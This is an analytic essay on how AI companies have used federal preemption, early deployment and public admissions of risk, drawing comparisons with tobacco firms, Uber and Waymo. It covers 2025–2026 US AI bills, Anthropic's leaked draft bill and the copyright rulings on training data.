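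The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Courts decide how much state law a federal statute displaces based on what Congress intended. In express preemption, Congress specifies in the statute which state laws it displaces. For example, a 1969 law forbade states to impose any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising of cigarettes labelled as the law required.

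Field preemption needs no such clause. According to a guide from Duke University (2022), it applies when federal legislation covers a subject so completely that states have nothing to add, or when the federal interest is dominant. Nuclear safety is the usual example. A state cannot set its own radiation standards for a reactor, although in 1983 the Supreme Court let California refuse new plants on economic grounds.

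Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when obeying the state law would defeat the purpose of the federal one. In the 1980s federal regulators let carmakers choose among several kinds of automatic restraint. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that an injured driver could not sue Honda for leaving out an airbag, because awarding damages would have taken away that choice.

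A federal law sets a floor if states may impose stricter rules and a ceiling if they may not. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require employers to pay more. The cigarette warning was a ceiling, because no state could require a blunter one. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, lists conflict with a regulatory ceiling among the ways a state law can obstruct a federal goal, so a ceiling can exist even if the statute never mentions the states. Congress can prevent this with a savings clause, which names the kinds of state law that remain in force.

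States can override their own cities and counties in much the same way. They usually face fewer legal obstacles, because local governments get their powers from the state.

### Why an industry prefers one legislature

If each of the 50 states had a 10% chance of passing a strict law in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that none would pass one would be 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%, so the industry would almost certainly lose somewhere. If only Congress could pass such a law, with the same 10% chance, the industry would avoid it in nine years out of ten. Real legislatures copy one another, so their decisions are not independent, but copying also means one defeat for the industry can lead to several more.

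A defeat in one state can also have national effects, because a company that cannot make a separate product for each state may end up following the strictest state's rule everywhere. Lobbying fewer governments also costs less. An industry can afford lobbyists in Washington and in every state capital, but not at thousands of town council meetings.

The drawback for the industry is that a defeat in Congress applies to the whole country. Companies therefore have most reason to want Congress alone to set the rules when they expect to do well there and the states are getting stricter.

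### Cigarette warnings and local smoking rules

In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission announced that it would require health warnings on cigarette packets and in advertisements, and several states were considering rules of their own. In 1965 Congress instead required the mild packet warning that the tobacco companies had pressed for. It also barred states and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on packets or, for some years, in advertisements. The 1969 law strengthened the warning and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television, but it also broadened the bar on state rules.

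The companies then argued that these laws also protected them from lawsuits. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the 1965 law did not block damages claims, because it only stopped governments from prescribing particular statements. The 1969 law was broader. Under the controlling opinion, its term "requirement" included awards of damages, since these push a company to change what it does. Smokers could therefore no longer claim that advertisements after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings.

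Claims of fraud, conspiracy and broken promises survived because the duty not to deceive people applies to every business and is not specific to smoking and health. After *Cipollone*, people could still sue a cigarette company for lying, but if it had printed the federal warning, they mostly could not sue it for saying too little. The Cipollone family dropped the case later that year, after almost a decade of litigation.

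By then, towns and cities were restricting smoking in restaurants and workplaces. Victor Crawford, a former Maryland state senator who had lobbied for the Tobacco Institute, told the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1995, when he was dying of throat cancer, that "we could never win at the local level". Councillors listened to neighbours who wanted the rules and resented a lobbyist from elsewhere. The industry's first priority was therefore to "preempt the field", in Washington if possible and otherwise in the state capitals. Tina Walls, an executive at Philip Morris, had written internally in 1994 that preemptive state laws would move the fight to legislatures "where we are on stronger ground".

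*State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* counts 33 states that preempted local rules on smoke-free air, sales to young people or the licensing of shops at some point between 1999 and 2021. Eighteen of them barred stricter local rules on smoking in indoor workplaces. Eleven of the 18 kept that bar for the whole period, far longer than the political fight that produced it. The other seven had it for only part of the period, and at least six of those bars had ended by 2009, including those in Illinois, New Jersey and Iowa.

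The state rules that replaced local ones were often weak. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* notes that no state had a comprehensive smoke-free law at the end of 2001, so every state that preempted local rules then held its towns to a standard that left some people exposed to secondhand smoke.

Uniform rules can be strict, however. In 1994, Philip Morris and other cigarette makers paid for a California ballot measure that would have replaced local smoking rules with a looser statewide one, and voters rejected it by about 71% to 29%. The companies did not want the statewide law that California's legislature passed that same year, which also preempted local workplace rules but banned smoking in most indoor workplaces.

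Other industries have since used the same method. The National Rifle Association sought state laws that prevent or limit local gun laws for decades, and more than 40 states now have them. Texas overrode Austin's fingerprint checks on ride-hailing drivers in 2017, a year after Uber and Lyft left the city because of them.

### The ten-year moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI-specific laws for ten years. Laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud, would have stayed in force. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that the moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing". Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, supports federal regulation of AI, so this criticism probably doesn't come from a preference for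 state regulation.

In the Senate, supporters tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband, then tried to save the moratorium by shortening it to five years. The compromise failed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, also voted to remove it once it was clearly lost.

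That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass the moratorium. OpenAI had asked the White House in March for federal preemption of state AI rules, in return for developers' voluntary cooperation with the government. Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times and argued for a national transparency standard.

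Of all the AI proposals, this one most resembles the tobacco industry's state laws. In one respect it went further, since even weak state smoking laws usually restricted smoking somewhat. The AI companies' motives are less well documented, however. Nothing as frank as Crawford's interview has come to light, and a company facing hundreds of state bills could sincerely want a pause while Congress wrote a law. But ten years was a very long pause, and the proposal did not require Congress to write one.

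President Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 to curb state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over these laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. It also asked officials to recommend legislation preempting state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*).

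An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the task force started with a weak case because, without a federal AI statute, state laws had little to conflict with. The government could instead argue that a state was improperly burdening interstate trade, but in 2023 the Supreme Court had upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states. The threat could still sway a legislature that did not want to lose its broadband money or pay for years in court. Like the moratorium, the order offered the public no federal protections in place of state ones.

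The White House's recommendations followed in March 2026, asking Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" in favour of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, while preserving some state authority. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes the recommendations as more nuanced than blanket preemption.

### The case for one national standard

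A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere. If California required one method of testing and New York forbade releasing a model tested that way, the developer could not comply with both. A state that regulates how companies train models also regulates products used by people in the other 49 states, who cannot vote in its elections. These are good reasons for Congress to decide, and a company can believe them without wanting to avoid regulation.

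Bullock expects the federal government to do most of the work if AI becomes a serious matter of national security, because it has far more staff, expertise and legal authority than any state. He says Congress should start building the necessary expertise soon, since that takes years. He points to June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 model. Officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes, and the company got no proper hearing.

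The state laws also have gaps that a federal agency could fill. Illinois will require outside audits, but the developer pays the auditor and the law doesn't explicitly authorize detailed rules. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. California requires developers to publish their safety plans but cannot require them to be useful. Bullock writes that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with a bare document that describes its precautions in general terms.

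Most of this supports passing a federal law, not overriding state laws. A federal law could create the expert agency, the audits and the minimum standards while still letting California require more. Only the complaint about conflicting rules is a reason to stop states from going further, and state rules on catastrophic risk conflict little so far. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially identical. The complaint may become stronger as more states pass laws.

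A ceiling may also be necessary to pass a federal AI safety law, because some members of Congress will not vote for one unless it limits the states. Whether that compromise is fair depends on the text of each bill.

### What the 2026 bills would put in place

| Proposal | State rules removed | Federal rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports, audits by licensed auditors |
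| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on the catastrophic risks that the act itself covers | Much the same, with emergency powers |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models |
| Anthropic's draft, leaked October 2026 | Laws on frontier safety, and state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Outside evaluators and a court procedure for blocking a model |

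Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had backed the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, as saying that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". She was right about the ceiling, but she exaggerated when she complained that the public would get nothing in return. The draft provided $100 million a year for a federal AI safety agency, which could license auditors and set minimum requirements for their work, a capacity no state had.

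It was unclear which state laws the draft would override, because no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating" and courts would have had no precedent to follow. The Washington Examiner reported that the Illinois law would survive, but Bullock treated it as one of the laws most clearly at risk. Some commentators thought the draft would override only the three state laws on frontier safety. Bullock would have accepted losing those three in exchange for the draft, but he expected courts to read the phrase more broadly and concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written. He also noted that if an auditor found a developer's precautions inadequate, the draft did not clearly require the developer to act.

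Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the bill in seven weeks and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it had five original cosponsors and that its requirements vary with the developer's size. The rewrite limited preemption to the catastrophic risks that the bill regulates, leaving states their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. According to Capitol Releases, the advocacy group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause but endorsed the new bill.

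Lori Trahan's office's *What They’re Saying* collects other endorsements, including one from Bullock, who called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". The supporters it quotes come from research institutes and advocacy groups, and none works for a frontier developer. This makes it hard to dismiss the bill as something the developers wrote for themselves, although it does not show that they opposed it.

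The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a real exchange, since it removes state rules on a subject only where it supplies federal ones. But the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, wants state laws to stand until their federal replacements are ready. Otherwise, developers could be subject to neither while the Commerce Department writes its rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Without such reports, regulators would depend heavily on what developers and their auditors chose to disclose. A Commerce Department with little interest in AI safety could also write weak rules, and Bullock noted that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

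Senate negotiators went further on federal power. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that their draft would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. The power to block a model goes well beyond anything in California's law. But a bill that overrides more state laws needs more federal rules to replace them, and a duty aimed at dangerous models would be a poor substitute for a state law on biased hiring software, for example.

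### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

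The draft would remove the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier safety, much as the FRONTIER Act would. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the draft offered much less in return. Evaluators could certify themselves. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the text did not mention the harm of leaving it available. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. If the rules became outdated, only Congress could strengthen them, because the states would have lost the power to do so.

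The draft had some merits. Its damage thresholds came from California's law. Hashim says it had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, pointed out that it left lawsuits for damages to the states, so it would not have given developers the protection that cigarette makers got from *Cipollone*. But it would have prevented state courts from stopping a model that someone feared would cause a catastrophe.

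Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces Cimino's defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and come only with a very strong federal standard, and compared it to federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. Both comparisons count against the draft. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and writes the standards that replace the states' own. For medical devices, the Supreme Court in 1996 allowed lawsuits over a device that federal regulators had cleared because it resembled older ones. In 2008 it barred many lawsuits over devices that regulators had approved after a full safety review. Federal law overrode state law where a federal agency had thoroughly examined the product, but Anthropic's draft would have given no agency the power to define a thorough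 examination.

Cimino promised to rewrite the preemption language. He said Anthropic wanted states to keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and wants much stricter rules, thought this would fix details but leave the federal standard too weak.

Amodei went further on 7 December. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news report, reprints a post in which he admits that the draft's preemption clause was too broad and says that federal rules should mainly be a floor. He committed Anthropic to supporting mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build its successors. The company would support state and federal bills that fit these principles or seek changes to existing ones.

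EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that the CEO also said he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task. That is hard to reconcile with a company spokesperson's statement to Politico in October that the bill represented Anthropic's published proposals and that Congress should act on them. Congressional offices had asked for the text, so it was not an unsolicited attempt to replace the FRONTIER Act. Even so, the company most associated with warnings about AI gave legislators a weaker bill than the one they already had, and promised to revise it only after a leak.

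None of this involved disputing evidence of harm, and Anthropic was arguing at the time that AI was becoming more dangerous. The draft resembles the tobacco industry's preemption laws in a narrower way, because it would have replaced rules that states could strengthen with a ceiling that was difficult to raise. The floor Amodei promised would instead let states set stricter rules, if the company keeps that promise when a bill comes to a vote.

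### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Congress had not overridden the state laws by mid-September, when Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mixture of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the FRONTIER Act's supporters would have to reintroduce it. Developers must still comply with the state laws unless Congress overrides them.

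## Deploying first so that the law must adapt

Even a popular bill can take years to pass. Companies keep signing up users in the meantime, and some depend on doing so. Pollman and Barry (2017) named this strategy in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* and applied the term to any line of business where a company's plans depend heavily on changing the law. Such a company faces a legal obstacle from the start and plans to remove it, often by operating before anyone has decided what the law allows. Carmakers, by contrast, have long lobbied against fuel-efficiency rules, but they did not go into business planning to change the law.

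### How Uber did it

The ride-hailing company Uber is the best-known example. When it started, most large American cities regulated taxis heavily, often by limiting their number and fixing their fares. A draft of Barry and Pollman's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2016) describes the conditions that favour such a company. It helps if the law is unclear or the penalty is only a fine. Mobile payment companies have been more careful, because in some states running an unlicensed money transfer business can mean prison. A company also has to grow faster than regulators can act, and its customers must be easy to reach and willing to complain to a politician.

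Uber reportedly ignored an order to stop operating in San Francisco, its first city. It later cut fares there and in Los Angeles by a quarter and paid drivers the difference, which attracted riders who would object to losing the service. When Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered it to stop, Uber sent its customers the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds of them emailed him. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave its drivers alone.

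In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting Uber's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed users a 25-minute wait and sent them to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan.

That victory lasted three years, until New York capped the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018. In France, Uber kept running its UberPop service after a new law made it illegal, and paid its drivers' fines. It gave up the service in 2015, and its executives stood trial. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage. Despite these defeats, Uber still operates in New York, Paris and London. By the time it lost, the argument was about how it could do business rather than whether it could stay.

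### Why this is not a doubt campaign

A company can follow this strategy without disputing any evidence of harm, because it relies on how disruptive it would be to take away something people already use. Uber's button may have been no more honest than a cigarette advertisement, since it showed the same predicted wait every time, but Uber was exaggerating the disruption a rule would cause, not denying a danger.

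Companies also pursue this strategy openly. Cigarette makers needed to keep their own research private, whereas Barry and Pollman found that regulatory entrepreneurs benefited from making a dispute as public as possible. Outsiders can therefore see much of the strategy without legal discovery, by comparing the date of a launch with the date of a rule, though they may still need internal documents to show that the company planned it that way. In an unusually frank remark in 2013, Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm now helps to fund the AI industry's super PACs, repeated a lawyer's advice that regulators would fight over who controlled bitcoin and that the investors' job was "to sneak through the fight". Because he was talking about digital currency, the remark is evidence of an attitude among investors and not of a plan for AI.

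Deploying first sometimes benefits the public. New York added only about 1,000 taxi licences in 75 years, while Uber put almost 12,000 more cars on the streets in four. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) finds "overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback" in this kind of conduct. Hiding research on cancer has no comparable public benefit.

But popularity is a poor guide to whether a rule is good when the harm falls on people who are not customers, or when customers do not understand the risk. Barry and Pollman discuss both exceptions, and both matter for AI. A doubt campaign can also help a company that deploys first, because delaying regulation gives its product more time to become hard to remove.

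### Training on copyrighted books

Developers of language models copied millions of books before any court had ruled on whether this was legal. US copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", which judges assess case by case, usually after the copying has happened. No regulator issues permits for it, so a company that wants permission in advance can only ask the copyright owner. The three companies in the leading cases approached this differently.

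Anthropic made little effort to license the books it used for training. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), it could have bought books but preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog". From early 2021 it downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. In 2024 an executive sent "an email or two" to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. Anthropic then bought millions of printed books, cut them up and scanned them. On 23 June 2025, about two years after Anthropic began selling access to Claude, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased copies were fair use, but that keeping a pirated library was not.

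Meta first tried to license books. Publishers Weekly reports that it discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, and that Mark Zuckerberg approved the use of unlicensed books after negotiations stalled in spring 2023. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Chhabria, 2025), finding its use of the books "highly transformative". Chhabria blamed the outcome on the authors' weak evidence about the market for their books, and thought that plaintiffs with better evidence "will often win".

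ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that built a legal search engine, first asked to license the contents of Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) recounts that Thomson Reuters refused, so ROSS bought training material from another company, which had written about 25,000 memos using thousands of Westlaw's short case summaries to frame the questions. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that this was not fair use, stressing that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and that its system did not generate new text.

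The company that began by asking for permission lost, while the one that barely tried to get it won on training. The judges ruled on other grounds, chiefly how directly each product competed with the originals, but a start-up could still conclude from these cases that asking gains it nothing.

Barry and Pollman would have predicted more trouble for the AI companies. Many of the best-known failed companies they describe, such as the file-sharing service Napster, fought national copyright law in federal courts, where judges with life tenure have little reason to fear a company's users. ROSS still tried something close to a "too big to ban" argument. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026), it told the appeals court that the government "heavily relies on AI models" and that fair use was "paramount" to national security. The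 judges called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

It is still uncertain whether the law has moved towards the developers. The two rulings from June 2025 favour them on training, but both came from trial judges, whose decisions other courts do not have to follow. The ROSS ruling carries more weight but concerns a different kind of product. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test the ROSS ruling's reasoning almost immediately.

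Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement won final approval in July 2026, according to the Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). That is 15 times the most that Meta had discussed paying for licences, although publishers never agreed to Meta's figure and the two companies copied different collections. The settlement was also larger than Anthropic's annual revenue, which Alsup had put at just over $1 billion. But Anthropic kept its models, and losing several years to licensing talks might have hurt it more. The writers whose books were copied had no way to refuse. They are the outsiders in Barry and Pollman's first exception, since people who enjoy using Claude do not bear the loss when a book is used without its author's permission.

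### Releasing chatbots to everyone

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview". No US agency licensed chatbots, so the company did not need to break or change a law. The release therefore fits only part of the definition. ChatGPT grew fast and had broad appeal, but there is no good evidence that OpenAI planned to use its popularity against regulators.

ChatGPT grew far faster than Uber. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives a total of 1.2 billion by September 2026.

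Many ChatGPT users were minors. OpenAI's terms told users under 18 to get a parent's permission, but at first the company did not check anyone's age. Italy's data protection authority objected to this, among other things, in March 2023 and ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and brought it back about four weeks later, after adding privacy options and asking users to confirm their age, which they could easily lie about. These changes brought the company closer to complying with the law and placed little burden on it.

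California's decisions in October 2025 show how much harder a ban had become. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring safeguards on companion chatbots, including for users who talk about suicide, but vetoed a stricter bill on chatbots for children. His veto message warned that the bill could lead to a total ban on minors using these products, and argued that teenagers had to learn to use AI safely. Five years earlier, when hardly any teenagers used chatbots, few people would have objected to the bill on those grounds. Newsom may have just thought the bill was too broad, but his reasoning still depended on chatbots having come into wide use before the legislature considered any safeguards.

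OpenAI ran into the same difficulty in August 2025, when it withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, and restored it for paying customers within days because so many users protested, some of whom had become attached to it. If a company cannot easily retire one version of its own chatbot, a legislature will find it even harder to remove the whole product. Attachment also makes Barry and Pollman's second exception relevant, because a lonely teenager may defend a chatbot without being able to judge how it is affecting him. The injury suits against OpenAI began only after hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT.

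### Driverless cars in California

Barry and Pollman also count Google's driverless cars as regulatory entrepreneurship, since the business could not succeed until states allowed the cars on their roads. But Google sought the change before putting passengers in the cars. California passed a law on driverless vehicles in 2012, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required permits for testing since 2014. Draft rules published in late 2015 would have all but banned Google's fully driverless design. Google waited for the rules to change, and California later allowed cars with nobody at the wheel.

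Uber tried its usual method in the same state in December 2016, when it put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit. It argued that the rules did not cover the cars because a person sat behind the wheel. A week later, the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. With so few cars and a permit system already in place, Uber had no large group of users to call on for support.

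Waymo, as Google's project is now called, did have many riders by November 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) puts its service at more than half a million rides a week. The DMV still barred it from California's freeways from 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents behind the decision. Three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV judged that the corrections Waymo had made after earlier incidents in construction zones had not worked.

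Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt in the construction closure and that it was working with officials to resume. It also stopped driving on freeways in its other markets, which the order did not require. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

The DMV could act quickly because Waymo needed its permission to operate. It added a restriction to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026) but let the cars keep running on city streets. It did not have to prove negligence to a jury or wait for a new law. By contrast, the eight attorneys general who want OpenAI to change ChatGPT have to sue, and the Commerce Department had to rely on its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw a model in June 2026.

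Requiring permits also has a downside. Fortune reports Waymo's own finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is even roughly right, each year Waymo waited for permission left people in more dangerous cars.

### What only real use can show

The best argument for deploying early is that some dangers do not appear in a laboratory. Waymo tests its cars on closed courses and then in phases on public roads, yet they still drove into a construction site.

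Rare harms are the hardest to find in advance. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles. A company's cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash for it to be 95% confident that they are no worse than human drivers. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take almost 14 years to cover that distance. Similarly, if a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 100,000 each year, a year-long trial with 3,000 people would have a 97% chance of finding no cases.

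Gathering evidence by releasing a product can also harm its users. At that rate, 12,000 out of 1.2 billion users would be harmed every year. The defence therefore justifies a gradual release much better than a sudden one, and only if someone who can stop the product sees the results. Waymo's release came close to this, since it expanded in stages and the DMV could restrict its permits. Chatbot makers, by contrast, hold most of the relevant evidence in private logs.

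A sudden release can even prevent researchers from collecting evidence of a product's effects. Economists could measure Facebook's early effect on students only because some campuses got it later than others. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in most of the world on the same day, so researchers have no similar group of schools or towns that got it later.

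## Earlier companies that admitted their products were dangerous

Some AI companies warn the public about the products they are releasing. Cigarette, oil and chemical companies have done something similar, usually after years of denial, and brewers and bookmakers put cautions in their own advertisements. An admission can protect a company from lawsuits, improve its reputation, give it a part in drafting the rules, or lead to rules that its rivals find harder to meet. It can also come before a real change in what the company sells.

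### Philip Morris stops denying

Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette maker, gave up its denials in stages. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018), a study of the company's files, reports that it told a Senate committee in October 1997 that smoking was addictive "under some definitions". On a new website two years later, it acknowledged an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer and other diseases. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Statement* (1999) pointed out that the company had reported the consensus without agreeing with it. Philip Morris agreed in October 2000. This was 36 years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report, so the admission told the public almost nothing new about smoking.

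Elias and his co-authors found two legal reasons for Philip Morris's website statement. First, smokers would have more trouble suing the company for hiding a danger it had told them about, although the federal warning label already gave it part of that protection. Second, the US government had filed a racketeering suit a few weeks earlier. The company argued that a court could hold it liable under the racketeering law only if its fraud was likely to continue, and that a company that published the truth about smoking could not be planning more fraud.

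That argument failed in 2006, when Kessler ruled that the cigarette makers were still deceiving the public and would probably continue. But because of the admission, Philip Morris also no longer had to deny the risk in court while insisting that smokers knew about it. It could simply say that adults had chosen to take the risk. When one of its executives told the World Health Organization in October 2000 that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, Myers (2000), in *Statement*, accused him of denying any responsibility for the resulting deaths.

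Philip Morris was also trying to repair its reputation. California Healthline's *PHILIP MORRIS* reports that the company launched the 1999 website alongside television advertisements about its work against hunger and domestic violence. According to Elias and his co-authors, the company spent $250 million on advertising to improve its image.

### Asking for regulation

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris and its rivals sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. Soon afterwards Philip Morris began to campaign for a law that would let the FDA regulate cigarettes.

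McDaniel and Malone, in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, studied about 3,000 internal documents to find out why the company sought regulation. In March 2001 a senior vice president, Steve Parrish, told the board that regulation would help people see Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate company. In the company's polling that month, the share of people with an unfavourable view of it fell from 50% to 35% when they learned that it favoured FDA regulation. Executives also thought some law was inevitable and expected the Republican Congress of 2001 to write a milder one than a later Democratic Congress would.

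Philip Morris helped write the bills. Its law firm prepared several drafts, and the company gave members of Congress suggested wording. When its chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, learned that one senator's staff wanted to repeal a clause that blocked some lawsuits by smokers, he told them the company would do everything it could to kill any bill that did so. The company hid its support for the two bills it preferred in 2001, to avoid seeming to dictate to Congress.

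The law Congress passed in June 2009 was stricter than those bills. The table compares Philip Morris's early demands, as McDaniel and Malone describe them, with the provisions listed in *Compromise or Capitulation?*.

| Subject | What Philip Morris wanted around 2001 | The 2009 law |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | No power to eliminate it or make cigarettes taste unappealing | The FDA may reduce nicotine, but not to zero |
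| Warnings | Text only, on a quarter of the pack | Large warnings with pictures, front and back |
| Advertising | No new limits on marketing seen mainly by adults | The FDA may restrict advertising |
| State rules | Keep the existing federal bar | States may regulate marketing, but not the product's design |

By helping to draft the law, Philip Morris got one it could tolerate. It kept the protection that mattered most to its business, since the FDA cannot ban cigarettes or remove all their nicotine. On almost everything else it got less than it had first asked for, and by 2004 it had already endorsed a tougher bill that the main health charities also supported.

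Rivals thought the law would also help Philip Morris by protecting its lead in the market. Lorillard, a smaller competitor, called the bill "the Marlboro Monopoly Act", CBS News reports. Philip Morris sold 50.4% of the cigarettes in the United States at the end of 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*. Limits on advertising do little damage to a well-known brand but make it hard for a small one to become known. The law also exempted products on sale by 15 February 2007 from the approval that most new products need.

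The rivals' complaint was self-interested but plausible, and Philip Morris found their opposition useful. One of its lawyers told a member of Congress that "it's actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", because nobody would then think the bill favoured tobacco. Opposition from rivals therefore doesn't show that a rule burdens the company that supports it.

Barker (2009), in *Thank You for Regulating*, considered an earlier version of the bill to be regulatory capture and compared it to the 1887 regulation of US railroads, which railroad owners first resisted and then shaped once they saw it was coming. His strongest point is that FDA regulation could mislead smokers. In Philip Morris's own polling, 63% of Americans agreed that it would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe, and the head of the FDA gave Congress a similar warning in 2007. Congress responded by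 forbidding companies to suggest in advertisements that the FDA endorses their products. The law also gave the agency new powers over cigarettes, so "capture" is too strong a word for the version that passed.

### "Smoke-free" and still selling cigarettes

In 2008 Altria, the renamed parent company of Philip Morris, spun off its foreign business as Philip Morris International. In 2016 the new company announced that it wanted a "smoke-free" world, in which smokers who would not quit would switch to other nicotine products, such as devices that heat tobacco without burning it.

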